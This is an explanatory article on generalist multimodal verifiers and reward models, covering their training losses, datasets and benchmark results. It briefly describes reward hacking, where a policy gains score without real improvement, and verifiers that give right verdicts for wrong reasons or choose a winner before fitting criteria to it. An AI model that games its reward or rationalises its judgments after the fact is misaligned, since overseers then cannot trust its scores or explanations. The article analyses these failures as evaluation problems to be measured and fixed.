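# Generalist verifiers for multimodal models: one judge for text, image and video tasks

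## What a multimodal verifier is and what makes it generalist

A multimodal verifier is a model that checks other models' outputs on tasks that involve images, video or sound as well as text. It takes a task and one or more attempts at it, and returns a verdict, which can be a true-or-false judgment, a score, or a choice of the better of two attempts. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, pick one output from several, and train models further. Until about 2025, most multimodal verifiers did one job each, such as scoring images generated from a text prompt. A generalist verifier does many such jobs with a single set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and researchers disagree about how far one model can replace the specialized ones.

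Suppose a picture-book publisher starts from the sentence "A girl in a red coat lets go of a blue kite on a beach." An image generator draws the scene, and a video generator makes a five-second clip of it. The publisher also stages the scene with an actor, photographs it, and uses a vision-language model (a model that takes images or video together with text and writes text) to caption the photograph. These three outputs can go wrong in different ways. The image may show a green kite. The clip may look fine in each frame, but show the kite sinking instead of rising. The caption may mention a dog that isn't in the photograph.

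Real tests are structured in much the same way. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer in several media, includes a request from someone learning to crochet, with separate written criteria for each medium. The video should demonstrate how fingers, yarn and hook move, the images should show the patterns, and the audio should pronounce "crochet" correctly. A judge can grade each medium alone, but this works less well when the media have to fit together. The paper concedes that some prompts would need a joint check, for instance on whether sound and picture are aligned.

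### Verifiers, reward models, judges and rules

"Verifier" is the broadest term and covers any model or program that assesses whether, or how well, an output meets the requirements of its task. A reward model is a verifier whose score is used to train another model or to select among its outputs. "Judge" usually means a general-purpose model prompted to evaluate outputs without being specially trained for it. The distinction between reward models and judges is not sharp. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, puts prompted general models and specially trained evaluators in the same class because both write critiques that can serve as rewards.

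A rule-based checker is a program with no learned components. It can confirm that the clip lasts five seconds, but no short rule can determine whether the blue shape in the sky is a kite. Where a rule does exist, it takes little compute. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to draw a box around the faulty part of an image. A rule then compared that box with the correct one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. In the alternative set-up, the verifier explained the fault in words, and a second language model compared the explanation with a reference. The rule took 0.021 milliseconds per sample and the language model took 20.2, but the two resulting verifiers scored within 0.001 of each other on a test of visual verification. The rule only works if somebody supplies the correct box beforehand, which nobody can do for every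 image a generator might produce, so learned verifiers are needed for the remaining cases.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can train the image generator on a verifier's scores, or it can train the verifier itself. The literature does not always distinguish these two uses. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) does so for two multimodal reward models, UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward, where the training updates the verifier, not the generator.

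### The common form: x, y and c

All three of the publisher's checks fit one template. There is a task input *x*, an output *y*, a criterion *c* (the stated standard for the judgment) and a verdict *v*:

$$f(x, y, c) \rightarrow v$$

When there are two outputs to compare, the verifier takes both and returns a preference, which may be a tie:

$$f(x, y_1, y_2, c) \rightarrow p, \quad p \in \{y_1, y_2, \text{tie}\}$$

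The notation comes from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for every item in its benchmark. For the image, *x* is the publisher's sentence and *y* is the picture. For the clip, *x* is the same sentence and *y* is the video. For the caption, *x* is the photograph plus the request to describe it, and *y* is a line of text.

In an understanding task, the input *x* includes an image, video or sound, and the output *y* is text. In a generation task, *y* is an image, video, sound or 3D object. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and trains one reward model for both kinds of task. Image editing fits less neatly because *x* contains a picture and *y* is another picture. It counts as generation, but the verifier has to compare the two pictures to decide whether the edit was made and everything else stayed the same.

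Which output is better can depend on the criterion *c*. Suppose the image generator produces two pictures, one with the red coat and the blue kite under flat grey light, and another with beautiful light but an orange coat. If *c* is "match the sentence", the first wins, and if *c* is "make the reader want to be there", the second probably does. Jin and colleagues used this to build part of their training data. They took existing pairs of outputs, had GPT-4o write a preference that would favour one member of the pair, and used three other models to check that the label followed from the preference. Many reward models have no *c*. Their standard comes from whatever the human raters happened to like, and users can't read or change it.

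### What a verdict looks like

A verifier can score each output by itself (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scores where each candidate needs its own number and pairwise verdicts where only the order matters. Comparing every pair among *N* outputs takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 judgments, so ten outputs need 45, as *RewardAnything* (2025) points out, while pointwise scoring needs ten. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a model that avoids these repeated comparisons by reading all the candidates together and scoring each one in a single pass.

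A pointwise scorer can still learn from pairs. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores *r* into a probability that people prefer the first output:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, c) - r(x, y_2, c)\big), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two images' scores differ by 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is about 88%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score for the kite sentence would not change the predictions.

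The word "pairwise" can describe a verifier's training data, its verdict or the test it is given. The multimodal reward model in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) gives pointwise scores, but it is trained on pairs and tested on how often it orders a pair correctly. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in another sense, for comparing a generated image with a known correct one, such as a solved maze.

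The other main distinction is how the verifier gives its verdict. A discriminative verifier returns a number directly, computed from the model's last internal layer. A generative verifier writes its verdict as text, often after written reasoning, which takes time. The two distinctions are independent, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) classifies reward models by both. Skywork-VL-Reward, for example, is discriminative and pointwise. Jin and colleagues trained one verifier of each type, partly because their discriminative model performed well but did not explain its scores.

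Verifiers also differ in how detailed their verdicts are. If an image shows the girl, the red coat and the beach from the prompt but wrongly makes the kite green, a true/false verifier marks it "false", just as it would a picture of a tractor. Liu and colleagues instead split the prompt into *K* sub-questions, count the number *z* that the image satisfies, and score the image *z*/*K*. With four sub-questions, the green-kite image scores 0.75 and the tractor scores 0.

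### How developers use the verdicts

In best-of-*N* selection, a model produces *N* outputs and the verifier picks one to keep. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, using a series of pairwise comparisons to choose among ten images per prompt. They got better images, in about 47% of the time best-of-*N* took, by having the verifier describe each fault and the generator repair it.

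Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, to make outputs like the preferred one more likely. The verifier supplies these pairs. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) had their verifier compare ten outputs in five pairs, then score all ten. They kept the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser as the training pair.

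Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy model, produces a group of outputs for one input, the verifier gives each a reward *R*, and the policy model shifts towards outputs that beat the group's average. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, write the quantity that drives the shift as

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

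where *μ* is the group's mean reward, *s* its standard deviation and *ε* a small constant that prevents division by zero.

How finely a verifier grades affects what the policy model can learn. If the image generator draws eight pictures and none gets all four parts of the sentence right, a true/false verifier gives eight zeros. Every *A* is then zero, and the policy model learns nothing from the group. A graded verifier still scores a picture with three parts right above a picture with one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that graded rewards always rank two outputs of unequal quality correctly, while true/false rewards often cannot. The proof assumes that the prompt splits into sub-questions without loss and that the count of satisfied ones is exact, which no trained verifier guarantees.

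### From specialists to "unified" models

Older automatic measures of image quality did not learn from human preferences. One of them used CLIP, which rates how well an image and a text match. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward (all 2023) learned from people's choices between generated images. LLaVA-Critic (2024) judged written answers about images, while VideoScore (2024), LiFT (2024) and VideoReward (2025) judged generated video.

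These are specialist verifiers, each for one medium or one kind of task, and they use different scales and criteria even when the task is the same. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) describes VideoScore as scoring videos from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including factual consistency, and VideoReward as giving continuous scores on three, including motion quality. If the publisher ran both on the kite clip, it would have no obvious way to compare their results.

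Newer systems call themselves unified, universal or generalist, and the words cover at least four different claims:

- **Many media.** The verifier handles images, video, text and perhaps sound.
- **Many kinds of task.** It judges captions as well as pictures, or mazes and charts as well as beaches.
- **Many criteria.** It applies whatever standard the user states, or works out a fitting one.
- **Many answer formats.** It can score, rank or give a true/false verdict on request.

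A system can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in the others. UnifiedReward, trained by Wang, Zang and colleagues, covers image and video understanding and generation, and can both score and rank. But its scores have no common scale, because its developers kept the different rating ranges of the datasets they combined.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call their verifier, OmniVerifier, "universal". Its benchmark covers 16 kinds of task, from missing objects to robotics and LaTeX formulas, all involving still images. It could check the publisher's picture, but it was not trained to check the clip. In 2026 the developers of its successor, some of whom also worked on OmniVerifier, wrote that universal verification of visual outputs "remains at an early stage".

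Omni-Reward nominally covers the widest range of tasks. Jin and colleagues trained on text, image and video tasks and tested on nine tasks, including audio understanding, audio generation, 3D generation and image editing. The actual range is narrower, because the verifier receives 3D objects as rendered views, which makes that test another image test. Omni-Reward is also two separate models, and only the discriminative one has audio results.

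*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to score images and video. A model answers a long list of yes/no questions about the output, and the reward is a weighted sum of the yes answers, with weights fitted to human preferences. But the team fine-tuned one base model for images and another for video, so VisionReward is two specialist verifiers if a generalist must have a single set of model weights.

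A verifier can be general in its criteria but handle only a narrow range of tasks. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) presents UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its criteria to each prompt and output but judges only visual generation. For image generation and editing, the Thinking Reward Model of Bai and colleagues writes a checklist for each case and then scores against it.

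| System | Media of the outputs | Kinds of task | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, from Wang and colleagues | text, images, video | understanding, generation | set by the instruction | score or better of two |
| OmniVerifier, from Zhang and colleagues | images | 16 on its benchmark | fit between image and prompt | true/false with explanation |
| Omni-Reward (discriminative), from Jin and colleagues | text, images, video; audio and 3D in tests only | understanding, generation; editing in tests only | free text from the user | score |
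| VisionReward, from Xu and colleagues | images, video (separate models) | generation | fixed list of 61 or 64 questions | weighted sum |
| Thinking Reward Model, from Bai and colleagues | images | generation, editing | written by the model for each case | score |

A verifier that covers several media may still not judge them together. If the kite clip had a soundtrack, a verifier might approve the picture and the sound separately but miss that the gust of wind is heard two seconds after the kite has gone. *VA-Judger* (2026) makes this criticism of two broad reward models, IXC-2.5-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, neither of which was trained on comparisons of video with its sound.

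### The argument for one verifier

The publisher could keep three verifiers, one each for the image, the clip and the caption. The argument for keeping only one goes like this:

1. **Judging tasks share a form.** Each takes *x*, *y* and *c* and returns a verdict, so one model can accept them all. That much is true almost by construction, and it says nothing about whether the same skill fills the form each time. Bai and colleagues make the stronger claim that criteria vary from case to case while the process of deriving and applying them is common to all.
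2. **Training transfers between tasks.** Practice at catching the invented dog in a caption should help with catching the wrong kite in an image, and practice with images should help with the frames of a clip. Wang, Zang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and then test it. Without transfer a single model might still do every job, but it would have no claim to do any of them better than a specialist.
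3. **Scores keep their meaning across tasks.** A 4 for the image and a 4 for the clip should stand for comparable quality. Picking the best of ten images for one sentence does not require this. A single pass mark for everything the publisher prints does.
4. **Tests can establish reliability.** Accuracy on a benchmark has to predict accuracy on the tasks and criteria that users bring, including those the benchmark leaves out.
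5. **Judgments rest on the evidence and survive use in training.** The verdict on the caption has to depend on the photograph and not on how plausible the caption sounds. It also has to stay correct once a policy model trains on it, because a policy model can gain score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking.
6. **So one verifier can replace many.**

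## Training one verifier on preferences and stated criteria

Wang and colleagues found no collection of human preferences that covered both generating images and video and answering questions about them, so they merged existing datasets to train UnifiedReward. The raters for those datasets used different standards, so a verifier trained on the merged data has to learn which standard applies to each example. In UnifiedReward, the instruction in each prompt provides that information. Omni-Reward also includes preference pairs that come with a written criterion.

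### UnifiedReward's data and training

UnifiedReward was trained on about 236,000 examples from four task families. Some are pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred, and the rest are single outputs with a score.

| Task family | Pairs | Scored single outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 36,000 | 32,700 | 68,700 |
| Image understanding | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Video generation | 10,000 | 56,600 | 66,600 |
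| Video understanding | 17,000 | 34,000 | 51,000 |

These figures count training examples, not distinct outputs. For instance, the 34,000 scored answers about video are the individual answers from the same 17,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues had to convert several kinds of label. The Human Preference Dataset gives the number of votes that each of two images received, and the team marked the image with more votes as better, so the resulting training pair doesn't show how large the margin was. In EvalMuse, at least three people had scored each image from 1 to 5 and marked which elements of the prompt it contained. The team averaged the scores, counted an element as present if at least two raters agreed, and paired the highest-scoring image for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which favours pairs with a wide gap in quality. They call the merged collection a human preference dataset, although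 the 10,000 pairs for video generation come from VideoDPO, which ranks clips with a scoring system called OmniScore.

Each example consists of an instruction, the task input and one or more outputs to judge. For pairs, the target answer always has the form "image X is better than image Y", with "video" or "response" replacing "image" where needed. For single outputs, each dataset keeps its own rating range, and the team adjusted the instruction to match. The same model may therefore have to give an overall score out of five for one image and several separate scores for a video.

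UnifiedReward is a generative verifier, so it learns to write these answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is cross-entropy over the tokens *a* of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid \text{instruction}, x, y, a_{<t})$$

The training loss leaves out the instruction, the picture and the caption, so the model isn't trained to reproduce them. Where a dataset gives reasons for its labels, the team kept them, so the model also learns to write reasons. In a pairwise answer without reasons, almost every token is the same each time. Nearly all the information is in the first index, such as the "1" in "image 1", which determines the rest of the answer.

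Cross-entropy treats a score as text, not as a quantity, so it doesn't penalize a large error more than a small one. If the right score for a picture is 4, a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.6 has the same loss whether the other 0.4 goes to "3" or to "1". The model can still learn that 3 is closer to 4 than 1 is, because similar pictures in the data have similar scores.

Wang and colleagues started from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open vision-language model, because they reasoned that a model that already understands images and video only needs to learn to assess them. The finished verifier takes about one second to give a direct answer and about three to add a brief rationale.

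### Omni-Reward and the Bradley-Terry loss

Jin and colleagues also began by merging datasets. Their training set has about 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. Like UnifiedReward's, it draws on EvalMuse, VideoDPO and Open-Image-Preferences, but it also includes text-only judging. About half of the pairs (161,302) compare answers about images, while only 11,795 compare generated videos.

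GPT-4o wrote criteria for existing pairs of outputs. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma-3-12B then checked the criteria, which is easier than writing them because checking is a classification task. A criterion could favour either output, including the one the original raters had rejected, so a verifier that ignores the criterion and picks the output people usually prefer will get some of these pairs wrong.

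The discriminative model starts from MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images, video and audio. Jin and colleagues froze the image and audio encoders, so training changed only the language model and an added value head, a small component that turns the language model's internal state into one number. The criterion goes in the system message, which normally holds standing instructions. For the general pairs, the system message contains no user preference.

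The training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred output wins. With *y*₊ for the preferred output and *y*₋ for the rejected one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \frac{e^{r(c,x,y_+)}}{e^{r(c,x,y_+)} + e^{r(c,x,y_-)}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x,y_+) - r(c,x,y_-)\big)$$

With "match the sentence" as the criterion, the model might score the publisher's red-coat picture 1.2 and the orange-coat picture 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the red-coat picture wins is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

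The size of the correction also depends on the predicted probability *P*, because the slope of the loss with respect to the preferred score is *P* − 1. The slope is −0.31 in the first case and −0.69 in the second, so the correction is more than twice as large when the pair is wrongly ordered. Once the preferred picture leads by 3 points, *P* is 0.95 and the correction shrinks to 0.05.

### Why a shared verifier needs the criterion

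"Better" usually means more accurate for a caption, but for the kite clip it could mean that the clip follows its prompt, looks good, or shows the kite moving realistically. The training sources also differ in what they count as better. RLAIF-V, the largest one in Omni-Reward, aims to reduce invented content in answers about images, while VideoDPO combines visual quality with fit to the prompt.

The loss shows what goes wrong when two standards apply to the same pair. Suppose the data contains the two beach pictures twice. Under "match the sentence" the red coat wins, and under "make the reader want to be there" the orange coat wins. Without *c* as an input, the model must give the same score difference *d* both times, and the total loss is

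$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest at *d* = 0, where it is 0.69 per example. The model minimizes it by scoring the pictures equally, so it learns nothing from either label. If the model is given *c*, it can score the red coat 2 points higher under one criterion and 2 points lower under the other, which reduces the loss to 0.13 per example.

Real data is rarely split so evenly. If 70% of the labels favour the red coat, the best single score difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A verifier without criteria learns roughly how often each consideration decided the labellers' choices, which is fine if the publisher's priorities match theirs.

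A specialist verifier can often work without the stated criteria *c* because its developers built one standard into its data. A generalist can partly do without them too, because it can infer the kind of task from the input. For example, a photograph with a question calls for accuracy, unlike a sentence with two video clips. But the generalist can't infer which of several standards a user wants applied to the clips. VideoGen-RewardBench, a test of video verifiers, has separate human labels for visual quality, motion quality, fit to the text and overall quality. Wang and colleagues used only the overall label, so their result doesn't show whether UnifiedReward can judge motion alone when asked.

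### Removing the criterion data

To test whether the written criteria helped, Jin and colleagues retrained MiniCPM-o-2.6 without them, on the general pairs only. Average accuracy on their benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, fell from 65.36% to 58.67%. The table gives the result for each task when the verifier can also declare a tie. The second column compares the two training sets.

| Outputs judged | Training pairs of this kind removed | All data | General pairs only |
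|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 24,277 of 74,277 | 75.30 | 54.92 |
| Answers about images | 28,178 of 161,302 | 60.23 | 49.80 |
| Answers about video | none in either set | 68.85 | 64.79 |
| Answers about audio | none in either set | 70.59 | 55.74 |
| Generated images | 17,064 of 70,008 | 58.35 | 59.14 |
| Generated video | 0 of 11,795 | 64.08 | 61.06 |
| Generated audio | none in either set | 63.99 | 64.00 |
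| 3D objects | none in either set | 67.88 | 64.90 |
| Edited images | none in either set | 58.95 | 53.71 |

The four tasks with text answers account for about five-sixths of the loss in accuracy, and text judging alone accounts for a third. Accuracy on generated images rose slightly, even though the team had removed 17,064 image pairs that came with criteria.

The second run differs from the first in more than the criteria. It has 22% fewer pairs overall and a third fewer text pairs, and accuracy fell most on text. It also lacks UltraFeedback, VLFeedback and Open-Image-Preferences, which enter the training set only through the pairs with criteria. VLFeedback supplied some of the prompts for the benchmark's questions about images, so part of the 10-point drop on that task could reflect less training on that kind of question. The second model was also never trained with user criteria in its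 system message, which every benchmark item includes, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input.

A shortage of data does not explain everything. On text pairs without ties, MiniCPM-o-2.6 had 74.04% accuracy before any of this training, 62.30% after training on the general pairs, and 85.79% after training on all the data. The general pairs included 50,000 text pairs, and having less data should lead to a smaller gain, not a loss of nearly 12 points. Accuracy on answers about images followed the same pattern, at 66.05% before training, 61.40% with the general pairs and 72.79% with all the data. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model wrote a verdict after reading both outputs, while the trained models scored each output separately. Still, the most likely explanation is that general preferences taught the model to favour what people usually like and give less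 weight to the criterion.

Accuracy on audio answers also fell without the criterion pairs, by almost 15 points, even though neither training set contains any audio. The verifier must therefore have learned something from those pairs that carries over to other media, or at least to other questions with text answers.

A cleaner experiment would replace the 69,519 pairs with criteria with the same number of new general pairs from the same sources. Keeping the pairs but deleting their criteria would not work as well, because some labels would then contradict the original raters for no visible reason. The existing result supports training on criteria if users will state criteria. It does not measure whether such data helps on tests without criteria, and the 6.69-point difference is a poor estimate of the criteria's own contribution.

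### Scoring several candidates in one pass

A discriminative verifier such as Omni-Reward's processes one output at a time, so to rank four answers about a clip, it processes the clip four times. The clip is usually far longer than the answers. *You Only Judge Once*, from April 2026, removes this repetition by putting the question, the clip and all *N* answers into one sequence, with a special marker between answers. A small network then turns the model's internal state at the end of each answer into a score.

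Training then compares all the scores at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5, and the first is correct, the formula gives it a probability of 0.52 and a loss of 0.66. The formula uses only which answer is best and ignores the order of the other three. A loss that models the full ranking did slightly worse, averaging 63.8% against 64.8% across six benchmarks.

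The method saves more time when the candidates share more input. On one H100 graphics processor with four candidates, the single pass was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate passes for video, and about twice as fast for images. The video questions averaged 12,539 tokens and the image questions 2,636, so rereading the question for each candidate took much longer for video. As the number of candidates rose from two to 16, the time for the single pass stayed nearly constant, while the time for separate passes grew in proportion.

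All of these tests involve text answers about a shared image or video. When a publisher ranks four generated clips, the clips are the candidates and the only shared input is a one-sentence prompt, so the verifier has to read all four clips whichever method it uses. A single pass should therefore save much less compute on generation tasks, and its longer sequence could even use more compute than separate passes.

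Reading candidates together also changes their scores. Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it, so the model scores the first answer without any comparison and the last after reading all the others. The team shuffled the order in training to keep the model from favouring a position. Even so, the same caption could score differently when grouped with different candidates.

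Joint scoring was more accurate on average than separate scoring, but the advantage seems to depend a good deal on the starting model. The team trained verifiers both ways on a 73,000-example subset of its data. With Molmo2-4B as the starting model, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring was more accurate on all three image benchmarks that use pairs. Five of the six joint scores for Qwen are identical to those in the paper's main results, where the developers describe training on 436,000 examples, so it is unclear how closely the two Qwen runs match.

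The stronger case for joint scoring comes from training other models. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so scores don't need to be comparable across groups. The researchers used each type of verifier to train Molmo2-4B, with four answers per prompt. On WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, the joint verifier raised the model's win rate from 54.6% to 60.2%, while the best of several configurations with the separate verifier raised it to 55.8%. On LLaVA-Bench, the joint verifier raised the score from 92.4 to 97.0, and the separate one lowered it to 91.6. GPT-4 judged both tests, so these results reflect its ratings.

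### When criteria conflict

Training a verifier on criteria is useful only if the verifier changes its verdict when the criterion changes. Jin and colleagues checked this with general models as judges. They first asked each model for a preference without a criterion, then gave it the criterion and split the pairs by whether its first preference matched the correct answer. On the pairs where it didn't match, accuracy under the criterion was lower by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' initial preferences may have overridden the criterion. Difficulty could also explain part of the gap, since a judge that misreads a picture will tend to be wrong with or without the criterion.

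*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test. It collects several human verdicts on the same pair of answers, each for a different criterion. Suppose the publisher has one caption that describes the beach vividly but mentions a dog that isn't there, and another that is plain but correct. The first wins on expressiveness and the second on factuality. The benchmark has 1,425 such verdicts across 425 prompts, and for 315 of the prompts, at least two criteria favor different answers. Judges see one criterion at a time.

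The test has three measures:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of prompts on which a judge gets every criterion right.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** looks only at prompts with a conflict. It is the share on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least one pair of conflicting criteria, right or wrong.
- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which both verdicts are right.

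A judge that prefers the vivid caption on both criteria is right on one of them but scores zero on all three measures for that prompt. A judge that rates the plain caption more expressive and the vivid one more factual is wrong on both, so ordinary accuracy would rank it below the first judge. It still passes the second measure, though not the other two, because its verdicts reflect a trade-off between the criteria.

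The best pluralistic accuracy among 25 models was 32.78% on open-ended tasks such as captioning and 53.17% on reasoning tasks. The measure is strict because one mistake fails the whole prompt, and each prompt has more than three criteria on average. If mistakes on different criteria were independent, 32.78% would correspond to about 72% accuracy per criterion, and random guessing would get roughly 10% of prompts fully right. The pairs are also deliberately hard, since the researchers discarded any on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality. The strongest judges tested, including o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

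In the fine-tuned judges, which included UnifiedReward, LLaVA-Critic and R1-Reward, Xiong and colleagues found that training on a single overall preference mainly improved judgments of how well an answer draws on the image, and carried over poorly to other criteria. This fits the drop that Jin and colleagues saw without their criterion pairs. But Omni-Reward's models were not among the 25, so *Multi-Crit* doesn't show whether training on written criteria fixes the problem.

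Some researchers supply better criteria at the time of judging without changing the judge itself. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that writing criteria for each individual case consistently improved untrained Qwen3-VL judges and brought one of them close to GPT-5.4 on a group of preference benchmarks. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model explains the choice in a preference pair as a list of separate yes/no criteria. The instructions require each criterion to make sense for a single output, without mentioning the other. "Is the coat red?" would qualify, but a question comparing the coat's color across the two pictures would not. These criteria can be reused on new candidates, and a user can read and edit them.

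A judge may pick a winner first, then list sensible criteria and score each one to match. Training that rewards only the final verdict cannot detect this. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a separate model, called a probe, that takes the two outputs and one criterion and predicts which output wins on that criterion, or whether they tie. During training, the judge is rewarded for the share of its per-criterion verdicts that agree with the probe. The probe can assess criteria the judge has just generated, without new human labels. However, the probe was trained on the same teacher model's evaluations as the judge was initially, so both could repeat the teacher's consistent mistakes.

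## Training a verifier to reason before it judges

A generative verifier can write its reasoning before giving a verdict, which lets it check an image one detail at a time. Few preference datasets contain such reasoning, and having people write it is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train the verifier by reinforcement learning on reasoning it produces itself. In the simplest version, a program rewards the verifier when its final verdict matches the correct one, whatever its reasoning.

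This kind of reward works well when a correct answer is hard to reach by accident. A model that correctly answers 418 to an arithmetic problem has probably done the arithmetic. But guessing gets a true/false verdict, or a choice between two images, right half the time. If the publisher's picture shows a green kite instead of a blue one, the model may answer "false" in one attempt because of the kite, in another because it mistook the red coat for orange, and in a third for no reason at all. All three attempts earn the same reward, so training makes all three lines of reasoning more likely.

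### How OmniVerifier's developers made their examples

To train OmniVerifier, Zhang and colleagues needed pictures and prompts that clearly matched or clearly didn't, so they started from each picture and wrote the prompt afterwards. Generating pictures from complex prompts wouldn't have given them such clear cases, because image generators often get an attribute or a position wrong, and a word like "serene" has no single correct rendering, so a picky judge can fault almost any result.

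The team generated some of the pictures with Seedream 3.0, using prompts from an existing collection to which GPT-5 had added objects, attributes and relationships. For the rest, the team took 20,000 natural images from the LVIS dataset and had GPT-5 remove the simple ones.

One pipeline keeps the image and changes the prompt. GPT-5 first describes what is clearly visible in the image, without speculation or subjective judgments, and this description and the image form a true example. GPT-5 then edits the description by adding or removing an object or by changing an attribute or position, and explains the mismatch. The edited description and the same image form a false example.

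The other pipeline keeps the prompt and repaints part of the image. A segmentation model, SAM 2.1, outlines every object. The pipeline chooses one, using the area of its outline as a guide to difficulty, and an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, paints over it. GPT-5 writes the prompt from an image with the chosen object highlighted, to ensure that the prompt mentions it. Otherwise the prompt might omit the object that the repainting removed, and the "false" example would be true.

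The team then kept only the examples on which another vision-language model, Seed 1.5-VL, gave the labeled answer in at least six of ten attempts. This filter should catch many wrong labels, but it also discards correctly labeled examples that are too hard for Seed 1.5-VL. It also isn't very strict, since 38% of examples would pass if the judge flipped a coin each time. The final training set has 28,000 examples covering objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

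### One example, from picture to reward

Suppose the pipeline starts from a photograph, and GPT-5 describes it as "A girl in a red coat stands on a beach, and a blue kite flies above her." The photograph and this sentence form a true example. SAM 2.1 then outlines the kite, and FLUX.1-dev paints sky over it. The edited photograph and the same sentence form a new example, with the label "false" and the explanation "The kite is missing."

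The model in training, which began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the repainted photograph and the sentence. Its instructions tell it to reason first and then answer true or false. The reward combines correctness and format in a ratio of 9:1, so on a scale with a maximum of 1 it is

$$R = 0.9\,C + 0.1\,F$$

where *C* is 1 if the verdict is right and *F* is 1 if the response has the required structure.

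The training algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO. Suppose it samples eight responses, all in the right format. Five answer "false" and earn 1.0 each, and three answer "true" and earn 0.1 each. The mean is 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.44, so each "false" response gets an *A* of about +0.77 and each "true" response gets −1.29. All five "false" responses get the same *A* even if only two mention the missing kite and the other three cite the colour of the coat, because the reward doesn't depend on the stored explanation.

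### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Zhang and colleagues gave OmniVerifier no written reasoning to imitate, but it learned to break a long prompt into a numbered list and check each item. The reward doesn't measure whether the list makes sense. In one sample response, the prompt asks for a smiling cartoon girl with sharp nails. OmniVerifier writes that the nails look normal and that the girl is frowning. It then names only the missing smile as an error and declares everything else correct, yet its verdict of "false" would earn the full reward.

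The test results suggest that this is a common problem. On ViVerBench, the team's benchmark of true/false questions, training raised accuracy from 57.0% to 65.3%. A stricter measure counts a correct "false" verdict only if GPT-4.1 judges that the explanation agrees with a reference. By that measure, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 55.9%. The gap between the two measures, which is roughly the share of questions with a right verdict but a wrong reason, doubled from 4.7% to 9.4%. On questions about a robot stacking blocks, verdict accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.8%, but accuracy under the stricter measure fell from 62.7% to 42.4%.

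Part of this growth may be harmless. GPT-4.1 only checks explanations for "false" verdicts, so a verifier that returns more of them has more chances to give a wrong reason. Still, the team's conclusion that a verifier doesn't need supervision on its explanations needs qualifying, because without it the explanations stayed fluent and well organized but many were wrong.

The experiment also can't show whether reasoning made the verdicts more accurate, because it compares an untrained model with one that had both seen 28,000 new examples and learned to reason at length.

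### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

Part of OmniVerifier-M1's reward depends on the reason it gives when it answers "false". Zhang and colleagues call this meta-verification. It requires a correct reason for every false example, which the data pipelines can supply because they created the error. When FLUX.1-dev paints over an object, such as a kite, the object's original outline shows where the error is. When GPT-5 alters the prompt instead, it also draws a box around the part of the image that no longer matches.

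The team compared the two ways described earlier of stating the reason, a box around the fault and a written explanation. A box passes if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 0.6 of the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the verifier's is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, so the box scores 0.67 and passes. With a 30-pixel error, it scores 0.54 and fails. Qwen3-4B checks whether a written explanation means the same as the reference.

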